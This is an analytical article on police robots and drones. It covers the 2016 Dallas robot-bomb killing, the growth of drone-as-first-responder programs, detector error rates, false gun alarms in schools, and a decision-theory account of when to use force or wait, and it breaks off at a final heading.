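# Limits on the lethality and autonomy of police robots

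## Police robots and the force they can apply

Police use robots where an officer would be slow, in danger or unable to go, such as near a suspected bomb, inside a barricaded room or above the scene of an emergency call. Most carry cameras but no weapons. A few have carried tear gas or explosives, and in July 2016 police in Dallas, Texas, used one to kill a man, which no US police force had done before. Police robots have since become much more common, and some of the newer ones do much of their own steering. Police departments, lawmakers and civil-liberties groups disagree about whether the robots should ever carry weapons and how much of the work humans must still do.

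There is no generally accepted legal definition of "robot". *Regulating Police Robots*, a paper by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari on how US law could govern these machines, uses the "sense-think-act" description, under which a robot is a mechanical object that takes in its surroundings, processes what it senses and then acts physically. This description is deliberately broad, covering both a drone that a pilot flies by hand and a machine that patrols a car park unsupervised. It excludes a fixed street camera, even one with facial recognition, because the camera does not act physically.

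### The main types

Bomb-disposal robots run on wheels or treads and often have an arm that can grip an object or open a door. A human operator drives the robot from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation. Some models automate a small part of the driving, such as stopping short when the operator steers towards an obstacle.

The best-known four-legged robot, or robot dog, is Boston Dynamics' Spot, which the New York and Los Angeles police departments have both adopted. Har and Lauer (2022) report in *Police can now legally use killer robots and they’ve already deployed them*, an Associated Press article, that the New York department leased its first robot dog and returned it early after a public backlash.

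Patrol robots move around a set area to watch it and be seen. The K5, from the company Knightscope, can patrol without human supervision, and New York police announced one for Times Square and its subway station. Knightscope credits the K5 with a 46% fall in crime reports in Huntington Park, California. Isaacs and colleagues doubt this claim and note that the local police chief could point to few arrests the robot had helped make.

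Drones have spread faster than any other type of police robot. In 2018 the police in Chula Vista, California, began launching them from the roof of their headquarters in response to emergency calls, and other departments copied the idea under the name "drone as first responder" (DFR). The drone usually arrives before any officer and streams video back. Departments like DFR for its speed and because it can spare officers a trip. According to Chula Vista's records, drones reached the most serious calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for ground units, and in nearly a quarter of cases the drone's operator could close the call without sending anyone.

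### Payloads, and force with or without a weapon

A payload is equipment attached to a robot, such as a camera, a gripper, an irritant spray or an explosive charge. Most of what a robot can do to a person depends on its payload, which is often the easiest part to change. The same chassis can carry a camera one day and a gas canister the next.

Lethal force is force likely to kill, such as gunfire or a blast. Manufacturers design less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers and pepper spray, to stop a person without killing. After the Dallas killing, the civil-liberties organisation ACLU pointed out that Tasers and other less-lethal weapons have still killed many people. It expected the danger of overuse to be greater with these weapons than with lethal ones, because police think less is at stake and may use them in confused scenes such as riots, where careful aim is difficult.

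Some products are hard to classify as lethal or nonlethal. Axon, which makes the Taser, bought a firm whose drones can carry what the firm calls a "sound distraction system". The system fires a salvo of five shots at 165 decibels each, compared with about 140 for a handgun. Because decibels are logarithmic, each shot produces roughly 18 times the sound pressure of a handgun. Other products are plainly lethal, such as a robot with a firearm that Ghost Robotics has demonstrated.

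A robot with no weapon can still hurt someone. Ground robots are heavy enough to injure a person they run into, and drones can fail in flight. Isaacs and colleagues cite cases from outside policing in which drones fell on people's heads, hit cyclists and sliced the tips off noses. An operator can also drive a robot into a person deliberately, and officers can attach an explosive charge to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, as they did in Dallas.

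### Dallas, July 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on officers policing a protest in downtown Dallas as it was ending. The protest was against police shootings of Black men. Johnson killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians. Police cornered him on the second floor of El Centro College.

WTVR's *How police used robot, explosives to take out Dallas sniper* (2016) reports that a 45-minute gun battle followed, then two hours of negotiation. The police chief, David Brown, said the next morning that the talks had lasted several hours (Chappell, 2016). Accounts differ on how the two sides talked. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) reports that they spoke by telephone, while CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* describes the negotiators at one end of a 44-foot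 hallway and Johnson at the other. Investigators later collected 118 shell casings from that hallway.

The police also disagreed about the man's state of mind, although they had hours to listen to him. Brown told CNN that Johnson had laughed, sung and asked how many officers he had hit, and that he seemed delusional for much of the standoff. Yet Brown also called Johnson "clear of mind" when defending the killing two days afterwards. The negotiator, whose surname was Gordon, recalled in Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* that Johnson was "very lucid, very sane, very determined". The disagreement doesn't cast doubt on the threat Johnson posed, since he had already killed five people and was still armed.

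According to Brown's account in The Texas Tribune (2016), the talks then collapsed into another exchange of gunfire. In an interview reported by the Dallas Observer, he said he had considered using a sniper but rejected the idea because it would have exposed more officers. He told his SWAT commanders to be creative and went to brief the public. By the time he returned, they had devised a plan, in only 15 or 20 minutes, to attach an explosive to the extension of the department's bomb-disposal robot, drive the robot to Johnson and detonate the charge. Brown agreed, and the explosion killed Johnson. The charge was a pound of C4, a military plastic explosive, according to KFYO.

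People made every decision in that sequence, and the robot had no autonomy over force. Officers devised the plan, and an operator steered the robot by remote control. Brown said on television that Sunday, "I approved it," and added that he would do it again (The Washington Times, 2016). When he summed up the force his department had used, he said eleven officers had fired at Johnson and two had used the explosive device (Associated Press text in The Washington Times, 2016).

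On 31 January 2018 the district attorney's office announced that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers (KERA News, 2018). All police shootings in the county go before a grand jury, so the referral did not imply suspicion. A grand jury decides only whether to prosecute particular people, so its refusal set no rule for other departments that might use a robot against a barricaded gunman. The evidence also stayed out of public view, so most of what the public knows about the first police killing by robot in the United States comes from Brown, who ordered it. The authorities had refused requests from the Associated Press and other outlets for the ballistic reports, surveillance video and negotiation transcripts, citing the open investigation. Brown wrote about the decision in his autobiography but said he had purposely not looked at the investigative file.

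### How far the machines have spread

The number of federal waivers is the clearest measure of how far drone-as-first-responder programs have spread. A drone pilot in the United States must normally keep the aircraft in sight, so a department needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly one from a desk to a call across town. The FAA simplified the process in April 2025. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained the new waiver by February 2026, based on FAA records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The FAA had granted 976 waivers in the seven years before the change. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, counted more than 1,100 agencies with the new waiver by March 2026, and the number for late 2026 is presumably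 higher.

These figures include fire departments and other emergency services, although Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* describes the vast majority as law enforcement. A waiver only permits flights, and some holders have not launched any drones. Nashville's police started a drone trial without a city council vote and announced its end on 6 August 2026, after a public outcry. A waiver settles whether the flights are safe for other aircraft, but not what the drone should watch or what the police may do with the footage.

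Still, Axon told shareholders in 2026 that a first-responder drone takes off about every 30 seconds in the United States. That would be roughly a million flights a year, though the estimate comes from a company that sells the equipment.

Software now flies the drone from a rooftop dock to the address while the human mostly watches the feed. The standard waiver is still based on one pilot per drone, but DroneXL reported in March 2026 that the New York, San Francisco, Oklahoma City and Omaha police are among the agencies that may let a single pilot run up to four at once. Some of these drones also follow people. After hours of San Francisco police drone video leaked in July 2026, Lipton told Truthout that the drones were "locking onto" licence plates and people and navigating by themselves.

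### Robotic force since Dallas

The known cases of force are few compared with how often police use robots. These are the cases the press reported, and a bomb squad's undramatic use of gas may well have gone unreported.

Two months after Dallas, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded hostage-taker. In June 2018 police in Dixmont, Maine, sent a robot with a small charge to knock down an outside wall of a house, and the explosion brought down the roof. Officers then shot the man inside twice. He survived and sued over the use of explosives, and the state settled. In April 2020 Maine police used a small charge to blow a door off a house during another standoff, and shot the suspect dead when he came out firing. Har and Lauer describe both Maine cases, in which police aimed the charge at a building and officers' guns caused the serious wounds. Dixmont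 is more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on small charges, because the police misjudged what theirs would do.

It is harder to confirm whether police robots have released gas. In July 2021, after a gunman killed a SWAT commander in Levelland, Texas, authorities sent robots into the house and then used gas to drive him out. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution does not report whether a robot released the gas.

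Felix Delarosa, 39, barricaded himself in a hotel room in Lubbock, Texas, and fired at officers, and a police sniper shot him before a police robot went in, according to JOE (2024). He threw a sheet over the robot. The operator shook the sheet off and fired tear gas into the room, and when Delarosa crawled out through the broken window, the operator drove the robot on top of him and pinned him to the ground, according to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*. The headline of The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas* attributes these actions to the robot, but the article says an officer was at the controls. The tear gas was a less-lethal payload, but the operator pinned Delarosa using only the robot's weight.

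The most recent American example involved less force. *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) reports that sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County, California, used a drone with a magnet to take a weapon from a suspect. The drone may have prevented a shooting, and anyone proposing a blanket rule against robots touching people would have to account for cases like this.

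The United States has had about half a dozen publicised incidents in the ten years since Dallas, and none of the reports describes another death caused by a robot's payload. Mark Lomax, a former head of the National Tactical Officers Association, told Har and Lauer in 2022 that after the predictions of doom in the months following Dallas, he had heard little more about the tactic until San Francisco briefly approved it that year. He explained that bombs damage buildings and harm bystanders, and that there are often better options in a crowded city.

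Isaacs and colleagues mention police robots outside the United States that have carried pepper spray, tear gas, paintballs and electric riot-control devices. Haiti's government has gone much further. In 2025 it set up a task force to fight the gangs that hold much of the capital, and the force attacks with quadcopter drones that carry explosives. Human Rights Watch counted 141 strikes between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, which killed at least 1,243 people, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. That is an average of nearly nine deaths per strike. The dead included 43 adult civilians and 17 children, according to Chronicle.lu (2026), and one drone exploded by accident at a police SWAT base and killed two officers. The attacks have also become more frequent. bne IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten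 months* reports 29 from August to October 2025 and 57 from November to late January.

It is debatable whether the task force in Haiti is doing police work. Private contractors work alongside its police units, it answers to nobody in the Haitian National Police, and the setting is closer to a civil war than to a hotel standoff in Texas. But the task force includes police, and Taipei Times (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has judged the use of lethal force against the gangs unnecessary and disproportionate. Police robots almost never kill in the United States, but it would be wrong to say the same of police robots in general.

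### Harm and autonomy

How much harm a robot can do depends on its payload, weight and speed. Its autonomy depends on its software and on how much the operator leaves to that software, which can range from nothing to an entire patrol. In the cases so far, harm and autonomy have not risen together, though people often talk as if they do. The Dallas robot killed a man while under full human control. A San Francisco drone that locks onto a pedestrian and follows him has considerable autonomy but carries only a camera.

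A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Dallas plan, since people made every choice in it. A ban on weapons would not stop the San Francisco drone from following the wrong man and sending armed officers after him. A department that already owns a drone that can follow a person by itself would only need to add a weapon to have both problems in one machine. That is why Project ION, Axon's proposal for a Taser module that drones could carry, drew so much attention.

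## How uncertain sensing leads to wrong actions

When police send a drone to a report of a man with a gun, any force that follows will depend on four judgements about what the camera recorded. Software detects a person in the image and classifies the object in his hand. Then an operator, or more software, decides whether he matches the caller's description and whether he means to hurt somebody. Each judgement relies on the previous one being right. If each is right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, all four will be right only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

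The uncertainty in a detection also tends to get lost as the detection is passed on. A detector gives every object it finds a confidence score, and the software discards objects that score below a cut-off chosen by its designers. *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (Sarmah, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a small drone streams video to a workstation and the software there draws a box around every person whose score clears the cut-off. A person who barely clears it gets the same box as a near-certain detection, while one who scores just below it gets none. The software prints the score next to the box, but a dispatcher who then says "man with a gun" over the radio leaves the score out.

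### What the camera records

Distance is the most obvious source of uncertainty. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) mentions images from a police search, taken at about 300 metres, in which each pixel covers 4 centimetres. At that resolution, a handgun 20 centimetres long would span five pixels. Police drones usually fly lower and can zoom in, but zooming narrows the view, so an operator studying a man's hand may not see who is standing behind the man.

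The effect of poor light is harder to measure. *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance* tested a standard firearm detector, trained only on clean pictures, on pictures distorted by noise, blur, darkness, obstructions and shrinking. Speckled noise reduced the detector's performance by far the most. Cameras produce more noise in dim light, so at night both the darkness and the noise probably impair detection. Brightening and cleaning the image first may help, and *Robust Firearm Detection in Low-Light Surveillance Conditions Using YOLOv11 with Image Enhancement* (2025) proposes a way to do it. But that study used ordinary pictures that were darkened artificially, so its results may not carry over to a real camera at night.

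Sensor readings also go out of date. A picture shows where a man was and what he was holding when the camera took it. Thirty seconds later, he may have dropped the object, or a different man in a similar coat may be standing in the same place.

### Finding people from the air

Detectors that do well on ordinary photographs do much worse on pictures from drones. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of research, reports that one well-known detector's performance fell by 50% on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images.

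Sarmah and colleagues trained a small, fast detector on VisDrone and report a recall of 41%, meaning it missed about six in ten people, and a precision of 57.4%, meaning more than four in ten of its detections did not match a person. They call it "highly reliable when it flags a detection", which is hard to reconcile with that precision. They also flew a drone at 15 to 30 metres over a university campus in Guwahati, India, and claim near-total reliability between 16 and 25 metres, but they judged those detections by eye and give no error rate. The drone missed some people who stood near banners and tables, and others whose clothes blended into the grass.

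Venkat and Anjali ran a more careful test, though their employer paid for it. They measured how a detector performs in places that are new to it, as most places a police drone is called to are. They used a standard detector, YOLO11n, on mountain-search photographs from 15 locations, and set the cut-off at one location to produce 0.5 false detections per photograph. At new locations, the detector found 45% of the people and produced 0.87 false detections per photograph, about 1.7 times the target. In an earlier run of the same test, the rate was more than three times the target. A department that tunes its system on a training ground shouldn't assume that the false-alarm rate will be the same elsewhere.

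They also filmed a person in red clothes walking along a bright gravel trail, and ran the detector on the footage in several ways. The table gives the share of frames in which the walker was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring points. This is a generous standard, because a frame counts even if the other 15 points are rocks or bushes.

| Height (frames tested) | Whole frame, low resolution | Whole frame, higher resolution | Frame cut into 24 tiles |
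|---|---|---|---|
| 117.5 m (109) | 1.8% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| 89.2 m (8) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| 60.3 m (26) | 23.1% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| 9.3 m (52) | 69.2% | 17.3% | 3.8% |

Cutting the frame into tiles worked best near 400 feet, the ceiling for most drone flights in the United States, and almost never worked close to the ground. A drone that descends for a better look could therefore lose the person it was following, unless its software changes settings on the way down. Tiling also takes 24 times as much computing as a single pass.

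On a second day, the detector was tested from heights of 60 to 117 metres on one person in ordinary clothes, who stayed still while lying in the open, sitting by a tree or sheltering half under the canopy. No version of the detector had the person among its top 16 points more than 7.5% of the time. With a bright vest, the figure rose to as much as 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres. The samples were small and came from one site, and height, pose and cover all changed together, so it is unclear which of them caused the misses. The result is still worrying for police work, because bystanders in a shooting tend to crouch and keep still, and a drone that detects people running but misses those bystanders gives its operator a false picture of who is in danger.

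Other tests had similar results. *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) reports that recall generally fell as each pixel covered more ground. *TDBench* (2025) found a similar decline for vehicles viewed in a simulator from heights of 5 to 150 metres.

Detection can work much better under the right conditions. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier project in which a drone with a thermal camera found 38 of 42 people hidden in forest, with one false alert. It flew at a height of about 35 metres and a speed of one metre per second, along paths the researchers had set in advance. They also describe a detector that had 84% recall on a benchmark. When other researchers ran it on 18,759 frames from a real search for a missing hiker, it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as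 people.

### From a hand to a gun

None of these tests required a drone to find a gun, which is much smaller than a person. Most published gun detectors work on footage from ground cameras and would presumably do worse on footage from a drone. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) halved the size of its test pictures to imitate a camera further away. The six detectors it compared then found between 40% and 76% of the handguns.

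The detector that found the most guns also used the person's posture, which can help because a body remains recognisable when the gun is too small to see clearly. Adding posture to the researchers' own detector raised its recall on the shrunken pictures from 66% to 76%, but lowered its precision from about 98% to 89%. It found more guns, but a larger share of its detections were false. Rastogi (2025), in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, likewise uses posture and actions to interpret what a person may be carrying. Detectors that rely on posture can classify an unarmed person as armed because of how he is standing.

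Unfamiliar objects cause a different problem. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a detector whose three categories are gun, knife and blunt object. Some of its training pictures were recorded for the project, because public collections contain mostly firearms and knives in scenes outside India. A detector with only these categories has none for an umbrella or a musical instrument, so it can either ignore the object or label it a weapon.

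Designers also have to decide what the software should do when one step fails. *Concealed Weapon Detection Using Thermal Cameras* describes a system that looks for handguns only where it has already found a person, which removes false alarms from the background. If it detects a gun but no person, however, it still sounds the alarm in case it missed the person. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that the less information the software has about the scene, the more it relies on gun detection alone.

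### From a gun to a suspect

The next step is to link the person in the picture to a description or a name. "Young man, dark hoodie" fits many people on a busy street, so a drone operator told to look for one will probably find someone who fits. Isaacs and colleagues note that some police robots can also carry face recognition. A face search compares one picture with a large collection and typically returns the closest candidates, even if the right person isn't in the collection. If one comparison in 100,000 produced a false match, a search of a million photographs would produce about ten false matches.

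Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. A face search on a still from the shop's surveillance video had returned his old driving-licence photograph. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that June that a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft itself, then picked him out of a set of photographs. He was held for about 30 hours. The investigators' check could hardly have caught the software's mistake, because the contractor was judging Williams's resemblance to the man in the same video the software had used to select him.

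Correctly identifying a gun does not reveal what its holder intends to do with it. He may be carrying it lawfully, or he may be the shopkeeper who called the police. Software that tries to recognise aggression from movement has trouble with much easier cases. *Real Time Multi-Class Weapon and Physical Aggression Event Detection Using YOLO26* reports that earlier systems of this kind confused violence with hugs and friendly gestures.

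### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Suppose a detector catches 90% of guns and raises a false alarm on 5% of unarmed people. Whether it is a good detector depends on what share of the people it examines are armed, which statisticians call the base rate.

When fewer of the people a gun detector scans are armed, more of its alarms are false, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector flags 90% of armed people and 5% of unarmed people. If it scans 1,000 people at scenes where one person in ten has a gun, it flags 90 of the 100 armed people and 45 of the 900 unarmed ones, so two in three alarms are right. If it scans a million passers-by, of whom one in 10,000 has a gun, it again flags 90 of 100 armed people, but it also flags 49,995 unarmed ones, so fewer than two alarms in a thousand are right.

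An alarm multiplies the odds that someone is armed by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 9 in the first crowd become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, while odds of 1 to 9,999 in the second become about 1 to 555. For nine in ten alarms in the second crowd to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 20 unarmed people to about one in 100,000.

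This is why it matters whether police point a detector at somebody whom callers have already described as armed or leave it running over everyone who walks past. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, take the second approach, running Omnilert's gun-detection software on thousands of cameras. The software has produced thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to The Banner's account of a report by the state's inspector general for education.

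### Why more frames add little

Video does not solve this problem, because consecutive frames are not independent evidence. If a system treated them as independent, and one frame multiplied the odds by 18, four frames would multiply them by 18⁴, or about 105,000. Someone whose chance of being armed was one in 10,000 would then look 91% likely to be armed after four frames, or less than a seventh of a second at 30 frames per second.

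It is a mistake to treat successive frames as separate pieces of evidence, because they show the same object in the same light from nearly the same angle. If a phone resembles a pistol in the first frame, it will probably resemble one in the fourth. In the extreme case, the same 5% of unarmed people trigger an alarm in every frame, and the odds that a flagged person is armed are the same after a hundred frames as after one.

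Combining frames helps against errors that appear in only some of them. When Venkat and Anjali gave their own small detector a short memory across thermal frames, its false alarms fell from 0.20 to 0.11 per frame. But combining frames can't remove false alarms from an object that keeps looking like a person or a gun. Venkat and Anjali calculate that 0.64 false detections per frame, at two frames per second, would produce about 77 a minute, and they caution that one object in the background could account for many of them.

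Checking the same picture with different software has a similar weakness. Venkat and Anjali sent the 16 most promising crops from each photograph to a larger model on the ground. This raised recall from about 45% to 54%, but they couldn't show that it reduced false detections.

Near-identical frames can also make published accuracy look better than it is. If researchers train a detector on some frames of a recording and test it on others, the test shows it scenes it has practically seen. Venkat and Anjali's small detector found 32.7% of people in a thermal collection under the published split, which mixes frames in this way, and 12.3% when they held out whole recordings. They call this comparison exploratory, and other differences between the two tests may explain part of the gap. In one release of the mountain-search photographs, 66 of the 103 test pictures were exact copies of training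 pictures.

### Two school alarms

The best-documented recent errors come from fixed cameras in schools, not robots, but a drone programme would use the same steps from image to police response.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating crisps. Omnilert's software raised an alert at 7:04 p.m., and the district's safety staff, who confirm or cancel each alert, looked at the picture. The staff had cancelled the alert by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's assigned officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon".

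Allen told The Banner that the officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him. They found an empty Doritos bag. In an interview quoted by ABC 17 News, he remembered wondering, "Was I about to die?" His grandfather said the following month that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where it happened.

The software made the first error, but the company and the inspector general disagree about why. The company blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, not to the bag. The human reviewers got it right within two minutes, but the communication afterwards failed. The principal had opened the alert from a text message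 and enlarged the video on a phone, which can hide later messages, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the grounds.

By then a tentative reading had become a police report of "a suspicious person with a weapon," which didn't mention that software had made the identification or that three people had already rejected it. One of those three worked with the county police department, and ten people in the department had received the original alert. So the information that would have stopped the response was available to the department for 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The inspector general also found that the school district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

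Allen is Black, and his family believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no evidence of bias and explained that the software considers moving objects, not a person's race. But software with no setting for race can still make more mistakes on darker hands or in certain neighbourhoods, and only a comparison of false-alarm rates would show whether it does. That comparison would not show whether the principal would have reported a white student, which Allen's grandfather also asked.

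On 9 December 2025, a system from the company ZeroEyes flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. ZeroEyes sends flagged images to its headquarters, where a person checks them before anyone calls the police. The reviewers wrongly confirmed the threat, and the school went into lockdown, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2025). The alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon "in the position of a shouldered rifle". An officer searched the classrooms and found nobody matching that description. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told him that the rifle might be a band instrument, as Zalaznick, in *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, recounts from The Washington Post.

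The object was a clarinet, and the "man" was a student wearing camouflage and a tactical vest for a themed dress-up day, according to News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025). One parent argued that the system had done its job, since anyone might have been fooled by a figure like that. She has a point about the reviewers, who saw the same costume, pose and long dark object that the software had misread. Their agreement therefore added less than a second opinion normally would. Everyone in the building knew it was dress-up day, which would have explained the picture, but probably nobody at the company's headquarters did.

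Officials in both districts said that the technology had worked as intended. In Baltimore County, that claim is defensible up to 7:06 p.m. In Oviedo, it is true only if the technology was meant to lock down a school for anything that a trained person could mistake for a rifle. Some parents may want that, because a missed gunman could kill many children, but it means that officers will sometimes arrive expecting a gunman and find a child.

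### Alerts from sound

Police in many American cities also respond to alerts from microphones. ShotSpotter, the best-known system, detects bangs and estimates where they came from, and company employees review the recordings before the police receive an alert. In August 2021 Chicago's Office of Inspector General published an audit of 50,176 such alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or about 9%.

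The other 91% were not all false alarms, since someone may fire a gun and drive off, and officers may not find the casings in the dark. The police response rarely settles whether a gun was fired, so nobody knows how often the software and the reviewers were wrong. The audit found that some officers had nevertheless cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. They were treating a collection of unconfirmed alerts as a fact about the neighbourhood, and using it to justify searching people who happened to be there.

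### When a closer look prevents force

The strongest evidence that better sensing helps comes from Chula Vista, which pioneered the use of drones as first responders. In 2019, callers reported a man waving a gun outside a taco restaurant. A drone reached the area within 90 seconds, and its operator, a police officer, watched the man and updated the patrol officers on their way. The operator saw him light a cigarette with the "gun" and told the patrol officers before anyone had approached him. The Chula Vista Police Department (2024) believes this information may have saved his life.

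According to Government Technology's *Drone Cops*, the man twirled the object and at times pointed it at himself, and it could have been a gun until he lit the cigarette. The operator recognised the lighter from its flame rather than its shape, and saw the flame because there was time to keep watching. More footage of the twirling would have added almost nothing. A person or program that had to decide in the first few seconds would very likely have concluded that the object was a gun.

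On 14 January 2026, callers in Everett, Washington, reported a man pointing a gun or something like one at passers-by. A drone operator saw that the object was a lighter, according to My Everett News' *Everett Police Share Drone Footage of Man Threatening People* (2026). Officers knew this before they reached him. They detained him and connected him with services. Police in New Westminster, Canada, also used drone footage to help identify a handgun-shaped butane lighter, according to Voice Online's *Drone helps police determine man had butane lighter shaped like handgun*.

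These accounts come mostly from police departments, which have an incentive to publicise their successes. A department is unlikely to release footage in which its operator mistook a phone for a pistol and sent officers in with guns drawn. Chula Vista's police had flown more than 20,000 drone missions by July 2024, and in announcing that milestone they still used the 2019 lighter as their example of a gun report that the drone corrected. They also claim that the video has let officers hold back from dangerous people in many other cases, but give no count. The lighter cases therefore show that a drone can prevent the use of force, but not how often it does so or how often it has the opposite effect.

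Camera footage may also not show whether a gun is real. Chula Vista police once used a drone to find a man who was pointing a gun out of a window near two schools, and ordered him to throw it down. It was a BB gun, according to KGTV's *CVPD responds to report of man waving, pointing gun out window*. In another case the gun was real. DroneXL's *Chula Vista police drone assists in arrest teen in shooting* (2021) describes an officer who watched a shooting suspect leave a car with a handgun, and used the live video to guide the police who arrested him.

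The lighter cases and the school alarms differ most in where the suspicion came from. In Chula Vista and Everett, people on the street had already reported a gun and officers were on their way. Without the drone, the officers would have met a man they believed to be armed, so a clear picture was likely to calm the encounter. At Kenwood and in Oviedo, nobody had reported anything; the cameras created the suspicion, and police would not have come without them. The same camera and software can be used to check an existing report or to raise a new suspicion, so a department's record with one use is weak evidence about the other.

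The timing of corrections also matters. Officers in Everett received the correction before they reached the man. In Baltimore County, it was ready much earlier but never got to the officers who needed it. A dispatcher who asked whether the alert was still active might have helped there, but better cameras wouldn't have.

Sensing errors matter more when the machine that responds to an alarm can also use force. The company Campus Guardian Angel plans to test drones in schools in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026. The drones can distract a suspected shooter, crash into him or spray him with an irritant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which opposes arming police drones at all, objects that the public demonstrations use stationary mannequins in controlled conditions. It also warns that a gunman might shoot at the drone and endanger people fleeing behind it, and that it is unclear whether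 the drones can see what is behind them. If a school had sent such a drone to the alarm in Oviedo, the operator would have seen a person in camouflage and a tactical vest, as the alert described, and would have had to notice the clarinet before using the spray.

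## How certain to be before using force

Suppose that before the man in Chula Vista lit a cigarette with his "gun", the drone operator had estimated an 80% chance that he was about to shoot someone. Whether 80% is enough to justify force depends on how bad each possible mistake would be and what harm could come from continuing to watch. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, compares options by their expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

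### The basic threshold

Let p be the probability that a person poses a real and immediate threat. Let F be the harm of using force on someone harmless, and M the harm of failing to stop a real threat. Force is a mistake only if the person is harmless, so its expected harm is (1 − p)F. Holding back is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected harm is pM. Force has the lower expected harm when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to

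p > F/(F + M).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M, so the units don't matter. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If wrongful force is nine times as bad as a missed threat, it is 0.9. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. That ten-to-one ratio would put the threshold at about 0.91. These numbers are only illustrations, and who should choose F and M is a political question.

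A weaker weapon lowers the threshold. If F is 2 for a Taser and M is still 10, the threshold falls to 2/12, or about 0.17. Five in six people at that level of suspicion would be harmless. This fits the ACLU's warning that police would overuse less-lethal robots.

The formula also assumes that force always stops a real attacker and never hurts anyone else. If force works only half the time, it prevents half of M, and the threshold for F = M = 10 rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If force always works but adds an expected harm of 2 to bystanders, the threshold is 0.6. The police in Dixmont, whose small charge brought down a roof, would have needed such a correction.

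### When the operator can wait

The operator in Chula Vista had a third option, to keep watching. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should decline to classify something instead of guessing, and the same reasoning applies to force. Deferral means withholding action while waiting for better evidence or passing the decision to a human. If the expected harm of deferral is D, force has a lower expected harm than deferral when (1 − p)F < D, which means p > 1 − D/F. Deciding against force has a lower expected harm than deferral when pM < D, which means p < D/M. Between those two limits, the operator should wait or refer the decision.

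| Situation | F | M | D | Hold back below | Use force above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting is cheap | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Waiting is very cheap | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Waiting is very cheap, less-lethal weapon | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Waiting is dangerous | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A man who is 80% likely to be a threat is above the basic threshold of 0.5, but in the first three rows the right choice is still to wait. In the third row, the option of waiting raises the threshold for using a Taser from 0.17 to 0.90. If a robot's operators could have waited, a department therefore can't justify a low threshold just by pointing out that the robot's weapon is less lethal.

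In general, deferring a decision is useful only if it does less harm than a wrong decision would, according to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field. When there are two possible answers and either error would be equally harmful, deferring must do less than half as much harm as an error. At D = 5, the two limits in the table would meet at 0.5, and waiting would never be the best choice.

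To apply the rule, an operator needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the limit, not its exact value. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the upper limit is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. This helps less when the limit is 0.98, because very few people or programs can tell 0.97 from 0.99.

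### Why a robot should usually wait longer

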